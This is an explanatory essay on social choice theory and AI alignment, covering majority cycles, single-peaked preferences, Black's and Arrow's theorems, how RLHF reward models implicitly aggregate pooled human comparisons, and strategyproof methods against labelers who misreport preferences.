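# Whether AI systems should infer or impose low-dimensional structure on many users' preferences

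## Majority cycles, single-peaked preferences and the median user

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what many people want into one decision. An AI developer faces this task when users disagree about how a system should behave and the system can have only one default. For example, some users want a chatbot to name the most likely cause of a symptom, while others want it to send them to a doctor. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study the general problem in social choice theory, whose best-known puzzle dates from 1785.

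Disagreement is far easier to handle when it runs along a single line, such as from low taxes to high taxes. Majority voting then ranks the options consistently, and a compromise position wins. When people weigh two or more considerations, majorities can contradict one another. Anyone who has to choose one behaviour based on many people's preferences therefore has a motive to look for such a line, or simply to assume one. An example with three options and a hundred users is enough to show how the line helps and what it can hide.

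### Two groups of a hundred users

Suppose 100 people use an assistant, and its developer must decide how it answers a medical question, such as whether a two-week headache could be serious. A cautious answer (C) names no cause and recommends seeing a doctor. A balanced answer (B) gives several possible causes, with qualifications on each. A frank answer (F) gives the most likely cause and a rough probability. Each user ranks the three answers from best to worst. A preference profile is the list of all users' rankings, and the table shows two profiles.

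| Ranking, best to worst | Users in the first profile | Users in the second profile |
|---|---|---|
| C-B-F | 40 | 34 |
| B-C-F | 13 | 0 |
| B-F-C | 12 | 33 |
| F-B-C | 35 | 0 |
| F-C-B | 0 | 33 |

In the first profile, everyone outside the top row prefers B to C, so B beats C by 60 to 40. B also beats F by 65 to 35. That makes B a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. C beats F by 53 to 47, so the majority ranking is B, then C, then F, with no cycle. Yet B has the fewest first choices, with 25 against 40 for C and 35 for F. A developer who counted only first choices would ship the cautious answer, C, even though 60 of the 100 users prefer the balanced one, B.

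B is also the median user's favourite answer. When users are ordered by their favourite answer, from cautious to frank, the median user has as many others on one side as on the other. Here the first 40 favour C, the next 25 favour B and the last 35 favour F. A group of 100 has two middle users, the 50th and the 51st, and both favour B.

In the second profile, by contrast, C beats B by 67 to 33, B beats F by 67 to 33, and F beats C by 66 to 34. This is a majority cycle, so the group has no Condorcet winner. Whichever answer the developer picks, about two thirds of the users would prefer one particular alternative. Each user has an ordinary, non-circular ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are added up. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the effect in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates this "paradox of voting" with three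 people.

A developer that changed the assistant's style whenever a majority preferred another would go from B to C, from C to F, and from F back to B, without end. Stopping after a fixed series of votes hardly helps, because the order of the votes then decides the outcome. If two of the styles are compared first and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins. C wins if the first vote is B against F, F wins if it is C against B, and B wins if it is C against F. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this path dependence and point out that it lets whoever sets the agenda manipulate the result.

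More elaborate voting rules do resolve cycles, but different rules can choose different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and a cycle among three options, in which three well-known rules produce three different winners. Some cycles are harmless. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that if no language model response is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other response by majority, there must be a cycle, but that a cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. In that case, the cycle is among options that all lose to the winner.

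The problem in the second profile comes from the 33 users who rank F-C-B. Someone who cared only about frankness, and liked the frank answer best, would put the balanced answer second. These users put it last because they dislike hedging. The frank answer is definite and so, in its way, is "see a doctor", but the balanced answer comes with qualifications. Hedging is a second consideration, on which C and F are close together and B is far from both, and a single line from C to F can't represent it. The preference is sensible, and many patients would recognise it.

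### Single-peakedness and Black's theorem

Single-peakedness separates the two profiles. A profile is single-peaked when the options can be put in a single order, called an axis, such that every user has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. A graph of a user's liking for each option along the axis then has one peak and no valleys. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that it would be odd for a politician whose ideal income tax rate is 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third.

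A group's preferences are single-peaked only if the same axis fits everyone's ranking. Any one person's ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as one that lists the options from that person's best to worst, so the property is a constraint only for a group, or for a person measured against an axis fixed beforehand. The axis does not need a meaning. List and colleagues distinguish the geometric ordering, which is all the definition requires, from an issue dimension, such as secular versus religious, which may or may not underlie it.

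Single-peaked preferences have no valleys, so only the options at the two ends of an axis can be anyone's last choice. In the first profile, 53 users put F last, 47 put C last and nobody puts B last, so the ordering C-B-F fits all hundred. In the second, 34 users put F last, 33 put C last and 33 put B last. No axis fits this profile, because all three options would have to be at its two ends. With three options, an axis fits whenever at least one option is nobody's last choice. With four or more, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, report that every set of three must meet this condition and that the profile must also meet a second one, which compares two people's rankings of four options at a time.

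The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why the property matters. If the number of users is odd and the profile is single-peaked, the median user's favourite is the Condorcet winner, and the majority ranking of all the options contains no cycle. Black was thinking of committees that vote on motions, and expected single-peaked preferences where the motions concern a quantity, such as the school-leaving age.

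Let M be the median user's favourite when the users are ordered along the axis by their favourites. If an option X lies to the left of M, the median user and everyone further to the right prefer M to X, because their favourites are at M or to its right and they like options less the further left they move from there. With *n* users, those people number at least (*n* + 1)/2, which is a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers every option to the right of M, so M beats every other option in a majority vote.

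For the rest of the ranking, suppose that majorities formed a cycle among three options, and let Y be the one that lies between the other two on the axis. Then one majority prefers X to Y and another prefers Z to X, where X and Z are the other two options. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that person ranks Z first, X second and Y last. On a single-peaked profile nobody puts the middle option last, so the cycle cannot exist. An odd number of users also rules out ties, so the majority ranking is complete. In the second profile, 67 users prefer C to B and 66 prefer F to C. The cycle comes from the 33 users who rank F-C-B, who are the only ones in both majorities.

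With an even number of users, the two middle users may have different favourites. Those two options and any between them then tie with one another. Black let the committee's chair break the tie, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*. Another remedy is to add one fixed, fictitious ranking to make the number odd. The first profile needs neither remedy because both middle users favour B.

The theorem concerns only the median user's favourite, not the rest of that user's ranking. Elkind and colleagues construct a single-peaked profile of three voters in which the majority ranking matches no voter's own. Strength of preference also makes no difference, so the 40 users who favour the cautious answer count the same whether the balanced one mildly annoys them or frightens them. However, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof, which means that nobody gains by misreporting a preference.

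Single-peaked preferences are sufficient to avoid cycles, but not necessary. If five of the 35 frank users in the first profile come to dislike hedging and switch to F-C-B, each answer is somebody's last choice, so no axis fits. B still beats C by 55 to 45 and remains the Condorcet winner. If fifteen switch, C beats B by 55 to 45 and becomes the Condorcet winner, again without a cycle. Users who do not fit the axis may therefore change the winner well before they cause a cycle, and a designer who checks only for cycles would miss the change.

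Black thought that when preferences are not single-peaked, the absence of a winner is "by no means exceptional". Several later studies of real elections suggest that cycles are rare, though List and colleagues caution that this view is not generally accepted in the literature. They also note that if every possible ranking were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would grow with the number of people and the number of options. Real preferences are more patterned, which lowers the chance. However, evidence from elections with a few candidates applies only loosely to a language model, which can answer one prompt in an enormous number of ways.

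### Arrow's theorem and the way round it

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better than majority voting, and set five conditions. The procedure must accept every possible profile, and it must always return a ranking, never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one may be a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows. Arrow proved that with more than two options no procedure meets all five. Majority voting meets the third and fourth conditions and in general has no dictator, but some profiles, like the second one above, make it return a cycle. If only single-peaked profiles are allowed and the number of users is odd, Black's theorem rules out cycles. Majority voting then meets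 every condition except the first, provided the profiles vary enough that the same person is not always the median.

Arrow discussed this escape at length. According to Barberà and colleagues, he was struck that it needs people to be similar in how they see the options but not in which ones they want. Whether a restriction is legitimate depends on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a procedure need not cater for someone who wants less. Nothing comparable guarantees that users of a medical assistant care only about frankness. If a designer assumes it anyway, the F-C-B users will still be there, and the procedure will have no provision for them. The alternative is to accept every profile and relax another condition. Conitzer and colleagues would give up the rule that only two options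 are considered at a time, so that the choice between A and B may depend partly on what people think of C.

### How human comparisons train a language model

Developers of language models seldom hold votes. Much of the aggregation of people's preferences happens in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one, often on a scale of several points that the trainers later reduce to a plain choice. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt one number, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the last step the language model generates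 answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Other parts use problems with checkable solutions, while RLHF largely shapes style and the preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

Developers aggregate preferences when they fit a single reward model to pooled comparisons from many people. The usual methods assume that everyone's choices reflect one true reward function plus noise, so when a cautious user and a frank user choose differently, the fitting procedure cannot represent them as wanting different things. Conitzer and colleagues describe the result as an implicit and "rather intransparent or flawed" form of preference aggregation. The fitting procedure acts as a voting rule, though nobody states it as one. The people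 who supply the comparisons may not be the product's users. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, and that outsiders do not know how much of the data behind the latest ones comes from humans rather than other AI systems.

A reward model has to give C, B and F one score each, and scores cannot form a cycle, so training on the second profile must produce a ranking that a large majority rejects on at least one pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which three types of annotator each have a consistent ranking but their pooled preferences form a cycle, and shows that the fitted rewards depend on which pairs of answers are in the dataset. In the running example, a dataset that compared only C with B and B with F would put C on top, while one that compared only B with F and F with C would put B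 on top. Whoever selects the pairs can therefore influence the result as a committee's agenda setter can, probably without knowing it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that even when there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, standard RLHF can pass over it because the scoring formula rewards an answer's average success against the alternatives.

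## What it means to infer, impose or induce one dimension

A reward model fitted to the second profile still ranks the three medical answers consistently, because its form allows only consistent rankings. With the first profile, a consistent ranking would reflect how the users really differ. Users' preferences may also shift while a developer is collecting them, until they fit a line they did not fit before.

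A designer infers an axis by running a test on users' preferences that could have shown there was none. A designer imposes an axis by choosing a model, or a form of question, that can only represent preferences along one axis. A process induces an axis when it changes people's preferences so that they fit one. Of the three, only inference gives evidence about what the users wanted beforehand.

### Inferring an axis

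For complete rankings, Elkind and colleagues give an exact algorithm that decides whether a profile is single-peaked, and finds an axis if it is, in time proportional to the size of the profile. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, with evaluation metrics as the voters and language models as the options. On a dataset called Human Aging, each metric ranks a different one of three OpenAI models first. The metrics' rankings are still single-peaked, on an axis with GPT-4-0613 between GPT-4-1106-Preview and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613.

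Passing the test for single-peakedness may mean little. A single ranking of ten options is single-peaked on 512 different axes, and only disagreement between users reduces that number. Two users with exactly opposite rankings leave one axis and its mirror image. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds that the real elections that pass usually fit many quite different axes, so the axis that a computer returns "carries only little meaning". All but two of those elections came from a set of boxing rankings that were much alike. They passed because the voters largely agreed, so they are not evidence that people who disagree do so along one dimension.

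Failing the test may also mean little, because a few users who do not fit the axis may not change the majority ranking. With large and noisy data, designers therefore tend to use a looser test, which measures how much better a model with two dimensions predicts people's choices than a model with one.

### Imposing an axis

The simplest way to impose an axis is to build it into the question. Suppose the developer replaces the three-way ranking with a slider from cautious to frank, and assumes that people like an answer less the further it lies from the point they choose. In the second profile, the 33 users who rank F-C-B would move the slider to "frank", and the developer would record them as F-B-C. On the recorded preferences, B beats C by 66 to 34 and F by 67 to 33, so the developer ships B, even though 67 of the 100 users actually prefer C to B. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked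 Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, considers requiring single-peaked reports in this way. The requirement removes cycles from the reports but forces some people to misreport, and he calls its merits "somewhat debatable".

A model can also impose an axis while learning from data, which makes the imposition harder to notice. A latent factor model learns positions for users and items from ratings, then uses those positions to predict ratings. Its designer chooses its rank, the number of dimensions along which users can disagree. At rank one, the ratings determine what the axis represents, such as frankness or politics, without anyone naming it in advance, but they cannot change the number of axes. If users disagree about frankness and, independently, about length, the model still fits one axis, which follows the larger disagreement or mixes the two. Community Notes, the fact-checking system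 on the social network X, learns an axis this way, with the number of dimensions fixed at one by design, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, acts as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences, and that a model's architecture can build in conditions such as treating all voters alike. The number of factors in a factor model is a similar choice. A designer who has assumed one factor can test that assumption by refitting the model with two or three and comparing the versions. The comparison must use ratings the model has not seen, as in the held-out test that Andreou and Sirivianos ran on Community Notes, because adding factors can always improve the fit to the ratings used in training.

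### Inducing an axis

Discussion can induce an axis by bringing people to agree on which dimension a question is about while they still disagree on the answer, a state known as meta-agreement. Pressure can have a similar effect on what people report. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a recent argument that moderation by consensus pushes raters in the minority towards the majority's view. If it does, later ratings will contain fewer disagreements than the raters started with, and a designer who tests those ratings fairly would infer an axis that the system helped to create.

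Conitzer notes that people sometimes suggest instead choosing the options to make single-peaked preferences likely. The developer of the medical assistant could rewrite the balanced answer to give each possible cause a definite probability. The users who dislike hedging might then rank it second, and the axis from cautious to frank would fit everybody. The developer would only have removed the option that made the second consideration relevant, without changing anyone's tastes.

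### A score, an axis of disagreement and an ordering of options

People who call preferences one-dimensional may have any of three different objects in mind.

A shared score assigns one number to each option but does not assign numbers to users. A typical reward model is one-dimensional in this sense. Kang (2026) observes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that standard alignment methods typically treat disagreement between users as noise.

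An axis of disagreement also gives each user a position, so the model can predict that two users will choose differently. The corresponding property of rankings is called single-crossing. Rankings have this property if the users can be lined up so that, for each pair of options, the preferred one changes at most once along the line. Elkind and colleagues give the example of voters ordered by income. If one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, we can reasonably expect every poorer voter to prefer it too.

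An ordering of options on which preferences are single-peaked doesn't assign positions to users. The single-crossing property orders the users instead, and a set of preferences can have either property without the other. For example, three users who rank answers C-B-F, F-C-B and F-B-C are single-crossing in that order, but their preferences are not single-peaked on any ordering of the answers, because whichever answer is placed in the middle is someone's last choice.

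Preferences can also be single-peaked without being single-crossing. Suppose four users rank answers of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. All four like the two middle lengths best, but two prefer 100 words to 200 and two prefer 200 to 100. They also split two against two over whether 50 or 400 words is worse, with each combination of views occurring once. Their preferences are single-peaked on length, but they are not single-crossing, because no ordering of the users places everyone on one side before everyone on the other for both disagreements. Elkind and colleagues use a profile with this structure to show that the two properties are independent.

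Single-crossing is a much tighter restriction than single-peakedness when there are many options. Ten options can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. A group that is single-peaked on one axis can include up to 512 of those rankings, while a single-crossing group can include at most 46.

### From ideal points to the median user's ranking

One common model produces both properties. Each user has an ideal point *u* on a line, each option has a position *x*, and the user's utility falls with the squared distance between them:

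−(*u* − *x*)² = 2*ux* − *x*² − *u*²

Political scientists use models of this kind to place legislators on a scale based on their recorded votes, known as roll calls. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) developed a standard method for estimating these models. Clinton and Jackman (2009) state the version with quadratic utility, in which each utility includes a random term and the researcher sets the number of dimensions.

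The term −*u*² is the same for every option, so it has no effect on which option a user prefers. The term −*x*² belongs to the option alone, and 2*ux* is a product of something about the user and something about the option. The formula is therefore a special case of a latent factor model of rank one:

score = user intercept + item intercept + user factor × item factor

Here the user factor is *u*, the item factor is 2*x* and the item intercept is −*x*². Voteview, a site about scaling roll-call votes, does the same for the choice between yea and nay, rewriting the difference between the two utilities as an intercept plus the legislator's ideal point times a slope.

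If the cautious answer is at 0, the balanced one at 5 and the frank one at 10, a user at 4 has utilities of −16, −1 and −36, and so ranks them B-C-F. The preference between any two answers switches at their midpoint, so the three midpoints divide the line into four zones.

| User's position | Ranking | Users in the first profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | C-B-F | 40 |
| 2.5 to 5 | B-C-F | 13 |
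| 5 to 7.5 | B-F-C | 12 |
| Above 7.5 | F-B-C | 35 |

The zones account for every user in the first profile. F-C-B appears in none of them.

The general factor model is less restrictive because an item's intercept need not depend on its factor, so it can reflect how much everyone likes or dislikes the item, whatever their position. Suppose C, B and F have factors −1, 0 and 1, and B has an intercept of −0.5 because everyone finds hedging slightly annoying. A user at 0.3 then scores F at 0.3, C at −0.3 and B at −0.5, and so ranks them F-C-B. Users at −1, 0.3 and 1 hold the three rankings that were single-crossing but not single-peaked. A factor model's rankings are always single-crossing when users are ordered by position, but there may be no ordering of the options that makes them single-peaked.

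To see why, take two items X and Y with intercepts *a*(X) and *a*(Y) and factors *b*(X) and *b*(Y). The difference between a user's scores for them is

[*a*(X) − *a*(Y)] + *u* × [*b*(X) − *b*(Y)]

As *u* rises, this quantity traces a straight line, which crosses zero exactly once unless it is flat. Users on one side of the crossing prefer X, and users on the other side prefer Y. The same holds for every pair of items, so preferences are single-crossing when users are ordered by *u*.

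The line-up determines the majority ranking. Suppose the number of users is odd, there are no ties, and the median user prefers X to Y. Preferences on that pair change at most once along the line, so everyone on at least one side of the median user also prefers X, and together with the median user they form a majority. The majority therefore agrees with the median user on every pair, so the majority ranking is the same as that user's and cannot contain a cycle. Black's theorem for single-peaked profiles guarantees only that the median user's favourite is the majority's first choice. In the first profile, both middle users rank the answers B-C-F, and so does the majority. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) shows that, apart from one special case built from four rankings, only single-crossing sets of rankings guarantee that some user's ranking matches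 the majority's.

The proof applies to the model's scores, not to the choices people made. If a designer fits a rank-one model to the second profile and takes a majority vote over the fitted scores, the result will contain no cycle, because the formula makes cycles impossible. But the model will misrepresent the preferences of at least one group of users. A consistent output is therefore not evidence that the users' preferences were consistent.

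### What a second factor changes

With two factors, a user's preference between two items depends on two numbers, so users who share one of them can still disagree. Suppose answers C, B and F score −1, 0 and 1 on frankness and 0, 1 and 0 on hedging. If all intercepts are zero, three groups of users reproduce the second profile.

| Users | Frankness factor | Hedging factor | Score of C | Score of B | Score of F |
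|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 33 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 33 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The lower two groups care equally about frankness but take opposite views of hedging. The three groups can't be arranged along a line, because each ranks one pair of answers differently from the other two and so would have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends. There is also no median user. Someone with the median value on both factors, 0.5 for frankness and 0 for hedging, would rank the answers F-B-C, but nobody in the group holds that ranking, and a majority of 67 to 33 prefers B to F.

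Even a very small second factor can matter when the options vary continuously. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) warn in *Polarization and Ideology* that if a space of policies departs even infinitesimally from one dimension, there is no median and many results in political science no longer follow. With three fixed answers and no near-ties, a slight dislike of hedging would change nobody's ranking, and the median user's ranking would still be the majority's. A language model is closer to the continuous case, since it can write answers that differ only slightly.

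Adding dimensions until a distance model fits reveals little about users' preferences. Elkind and colleagues report that a model with *m* − 1 dimensions can fit any set of rankings of *m* options, so two dimensions are always enough for three answers. A claim about dimensions is informative only if their number is small compared with the number of options and of users. Some personalised reward models use more than one dimension but still only a few, giving each user a short list of weights on features that all users share.

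### Why a good fit can mislead

One dimension predicts most votes in the recent US Congress, and many scholars have concluded that its members' preferences lie on a single line from left to right. Aldrich and colleagues tested this inference on simulated two-party legislatures of 101 members, in which they knew the true number of dimensions. They drew members' ideal points from bell curves in a space of between one and twenty dimensions, and separated the parties' averages on up to four of those dimensions. The members then voted, with some randomness, on randomly generated proposals. Across 3,600 simulations, the researchers fitted W-NOMINATE, the field's best-known scaling procedure, to 525 votes at a time. They measured how much it reduced errors compared with guessing that everybody votes with the majority.

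When the parties did not differ, a single dimension fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three. But a single dimension fitted well whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen if the parties were about three standard deviations apart on a few dimensions. The parties were roughly that far apart in the Senate of 1959 to 1961, perhaps the least polarised since the war.

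As two parties move apart, more proposals divide one party from the other, and knowing a member's party is enough to predict those votes. The member's views on the remaining dimensions show up only in votes that split a party internally, and these become a small part of the voting record.

One check is to scale each party separately. When the researchers did this with simulated parties, they recovered approximately the true number of dimensions. They then applied it to the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. The fit of one dimension improved greatly over the period for all senators together, but hardly changed within the parties. This looks more like several dimensions with growing polarisation than a shift to a single one. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reaches a similar conclusion by dividing up the votes instead of the members. It finds that the one-dimensional pattern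 in a whole Congress does not recur within individual bills, and that voting on most major bills has several dimensions.

The within-party check can also mislead, because if party explained everything systematic in the votes and the rest were chance, the votes inside each party would seem to need many dimensions when they contained only noise. Aldrich and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely, since legislators' positions stay fairly consistent over time even within their parties. They also concede that votes which split a party may reach the floor only under particular conditions, and that their comparison with the Senate is not a formal test. Their negative result is better supported, namely that a good one-dimensional fit in a polarised group is compatible with almost any number of underlying dimensions.

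An assistant with users from two distinct communities would face the same problem. If the communities differ on frankness, length and politics, one axis will predict most comparisons, and people who agree with their community on two of these but not the third will barely affect the fit. A designer should therefore check the fit within each community as well as across them. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that a system fixed at one dimension risks this problem and cannot detect it from its own output.

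### Predicting choices and describing values

Aldrich and colleagues accept that one or two dimensions predict much of what legislators do, but they object to reading those dimensions as a description of what legislators want. Votes may reflect personal beliefs, constituents' wishes or pressure from party leaders, and the scaling procedure cannot separate these. Aldrich and colleagues cite work finding that the low-dimensional pattern disappears in the Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties. Parties may therefore induce one-dimensional voting without changing anyone's convictions.

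An axis can also change in meaning and still predict well. Civil rights and abortion once lay outside the main dimension of voting in Congress, and joined it as the parties took opposite sides. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that what people call liberal and conservative may be "whatever divides the parties and nothing more". An axis learned from an assistant's users might likewise summarise whichever preferences happened to go together among the people who supplied the data, and fail with new users who combine them differently.

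When one dimension fits people's answers poorly, their views may have several dimensions, or their answers may simply be idiosyncratic. If the answers are idiosyncratic, a second axis would predict them no better than the first. Scholars have often taken weak constraint, meaning a loose link between a person's views on different questions, as proof of several dimensions. *The Structure of Political Choices* (2021) separates constraint from the number of dimensions and uses predictions of held-out answers to tell the two situations apart.

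The gap between prediction and values matters most for users near the middle of an axis. Suppose most people who want frank answers also want long ones, and the model has learned one axis that combines the two. It would place a user who wants frank, short answers near the centre, next to users who like moderate frankness and moderate length. The model may still predict a fair share of that user's choices, because its errors about frankness and length partly offset each other. But an answer written for the centre of the axis would be less frank and longer than the user wants.

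## The case for one axis and the objection from permanent losers

A developer might accept that an axis misdescribes some users if every way of doing without one had worse faults. The case for relying on a single axis has four premises:

1. The system has to behave in one way for everybody.
2. The choice of behaviour should not depend on the order in which anyone compares the options.
3. Nobody should get a better result by misreporting what they want.
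4. When preferences are single-peaked on one axis, choosing the median user's favourite makes the result independent of the order and safe from misreporting.

AI systems can tailor some behaviours to each user but not others. An assistant can learn how frank each user wants it to be, but a label on a public post looks the same to everyone who sees it, and all new users start with the same default. When users must share one behaviour, majority comparisons may not settle which it should be, since in the second profile the style that enters the voting last always wins. Black's theorem shows that this problem doesn't arise on a single-peaked profile, because the median favourite wins no matter when it enters the voting.

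Misreporting is harder to prevent. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if people may hold any ranking of three or more options, and any option can win, then the only non-random rule that never rewards misreporting is to obey one fixed person. A developer who wants honest reports and no dictator must therefore restrict either the preferences or the outcomes. The best-known restriction that works is to require single-peaked preferences, so the developer has good reason to hope that users' preferences are single-peaked, but would need separate evidence that they are.

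### Why exaggeration does not move a median

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, includes an exercise with five voters whose favourites are at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose these are positions on a scale from 0 (cautious) to 10 (frank). The average is 5.4 and the median is 5.

The user at 7 would like a franker assistant than either the average or the median gives. If the developer uses the average, this user can report 10 and raise the result from 5.4 to 6. If the developer uses the median, reporting 10 changes nothing, because this user is already one of the two above the median. Only a report below 5 would move the median, and it would move it away from what the user wants. A report of 3, for example, would lower it to 4. Likewise, any other user whose favourite is not the median can shift the result only by reporting a number on the other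 side of it, which moves the result further from their favourite. The user at 5 already gets the result they want.

The economist Hervé Moulin generalised this rule in 1980. The designer adds some fixed, fictitious favourites, often called phantom voters, and takes the median of the real and fictitious favourites together. With five users, the designer adds four phantoms, and the result is the fifth of the nine positions in order. Two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 cancel out, so the result is the ordinary median, 5. Three at 0 and one at 10 give 4, and all four at 0 give 2, the most cautious user's favourite. If all four are at 3, the result is 3 unless every user's favourite lies on the same side of 3.

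A developer can therefore lean towards caution without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate, provided it fixes the phantoms before it sees the reports. Moulin also proved that, among rules that use only reported favourites, these are the only ones that treat users alike, never reward misreporting and never choose a result when everyone would prefer another. So even with a perfect axis, the developer must still choose from a family of rules, and it cannot use the users' reports to decide where the phantoms belong.

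The guarantee no longer holds when a developer imposes the axis on people whose preferences do not fit it. Suppose the developer asks one user from each group in the second profile, with rankings C-B-F, B-F-C and F-C-B, to pick a point on a slider from cautious to frank. If all three answer honestly, the median is the balanced style, which the third user ranks last. If the third user instead reports "cautious", two of the three reports are at the cautious end, so the median moves there, to that user's second choice.

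### Strategic labelers in RLHF

People who supply comparisons for RLHF may have an interest in the result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show how a labeler can exploit a method that maximises the average reward. In their example, the first labeler cares only about the first of two features, and the second labeler cares only about the second. Answer *a* has 0.5 units of each feature, while answer *b* has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, *a* has a total reward of 1 and *b* has 0.75, so the method chooses *a* and the first labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for *a* drops to 0.5 while the total for *b* stays at 0.75. The method then chooses *b*, which gives the first labeler 0.75 and the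 second labeler nothing.

With more labelers, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case destroy almost all of the achievable reward by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler, can be manipulated too. But requiring exact strategyproofness can also sacrifice much of the reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labelers has cases in which it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten labelers.

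Their own proposal, the pessimistic median of MLEs, settles for approximate strategyproofness. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed data most probable. The method has four steps:

1. For each labeler separately, estimate how much weight they give to each of *d* features, using their *n* comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the labeler's true weights.
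3. Pick one point from every labeler's region and take the median weight on each feature. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could behave, by the lowest reward that any candidate median gives it, and choose the policy with the best score.

The method assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It also assumes that the average features of the available policies fill a box, so that the model can raise or lower any feature without disturbing the others. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the most that labeler *i* can then gain by misreporting is

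κ*ᵢ* × √(*d*/*n*)

where κ*ᵢ* is larger the less thoroughly the labeler's comparisons cover the range of possible policies. Guarantees for RLHF usually require good data only about the best policy. This one requires it about all of them, since a dishonest labeler might steer the model anywhere. The labeler cannot influence κ*ᵢ*, which depends on the answers they compare and not on which ones they pick.

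The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(*d*/*k*) plus a term proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*). A developer who doubles the number of labelers must therefore collect four times as many comparisons from each, which is eight times as many in total, to keep the second term from growing. The √(*d*/*k*) term depends on the median of the labelers' weights being close to their mean. If 60% of a population give a feature no weight and 40% give it a large weight, the median weight is zero however many people take part, and the method ignores the feature.

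The assumption that features can move independently matters as much as the use of the median. Under that assumption, and with known weights, the best policy pushes each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, which amounts to a majority vote on that feature. The two-labeler example doesn't satisfy the assumption, because with only *a* and *b* to choose from, the model can't increase the first feature without reducing the second. Many features of text are tied together in the same way. For example, an answer can't list every possible cause of a headache and also be as short as possible.

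This method takes one median per feature, so it doesn't require a single axis. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) obtain exact strategyproofness with many features by counting only which way each user would decide each query, in a model without estimation error. A developer who worries mainly about misreporting can therefore keep several dimensions if the features can vary independently.

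### What a second dimension costs

With two dimensions it is the stable winner that is usually lost. Let three users have their favourite outcomes at the corners P, Q and R of a triangle, and let each prefer outcomes that are nearer to their own favourite. Take any outcome X. The lines through PQ, QR and RP have no point in common, so X lies off at least one of them. Suppose it lies off PQ, and let X′ be its projection, the nearest point to X on that line. The segment from X to X′ meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem

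PX² = PX′² + XX′²

and the same holds with Q in place of P. Both users are therefore closer to X′ than to X, and they outvote the third. The argument applies to the other two lines as well, so every outcome loses to its projection onto a line through some two users, and there is no Condorcet winner.

For example, let the horizontal position stand for frankness and the vertical one for length, with the three users' favourites at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The median is 0 on each dimension, which makes (0, 0) the natural compromise. But (5, 5) is closer to the second and third users' favourites, so it beats (0, 0) by two to one. The first and second users prefer (5, 0) to (5, 5), and the first and third prefer (0, 0) to (5, 0), which completes a majority cycle.

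Taking the median on each dimension remains strategyproof here, because no user can move either median closer to their favourite by misreporting. But the result depends on how the designer describes the options. If the designer uses the sum of frankness and length as one dimension and their difference as the other, the medians are 10 and 0, which correspond to (5, 5) instead of (0, 0).

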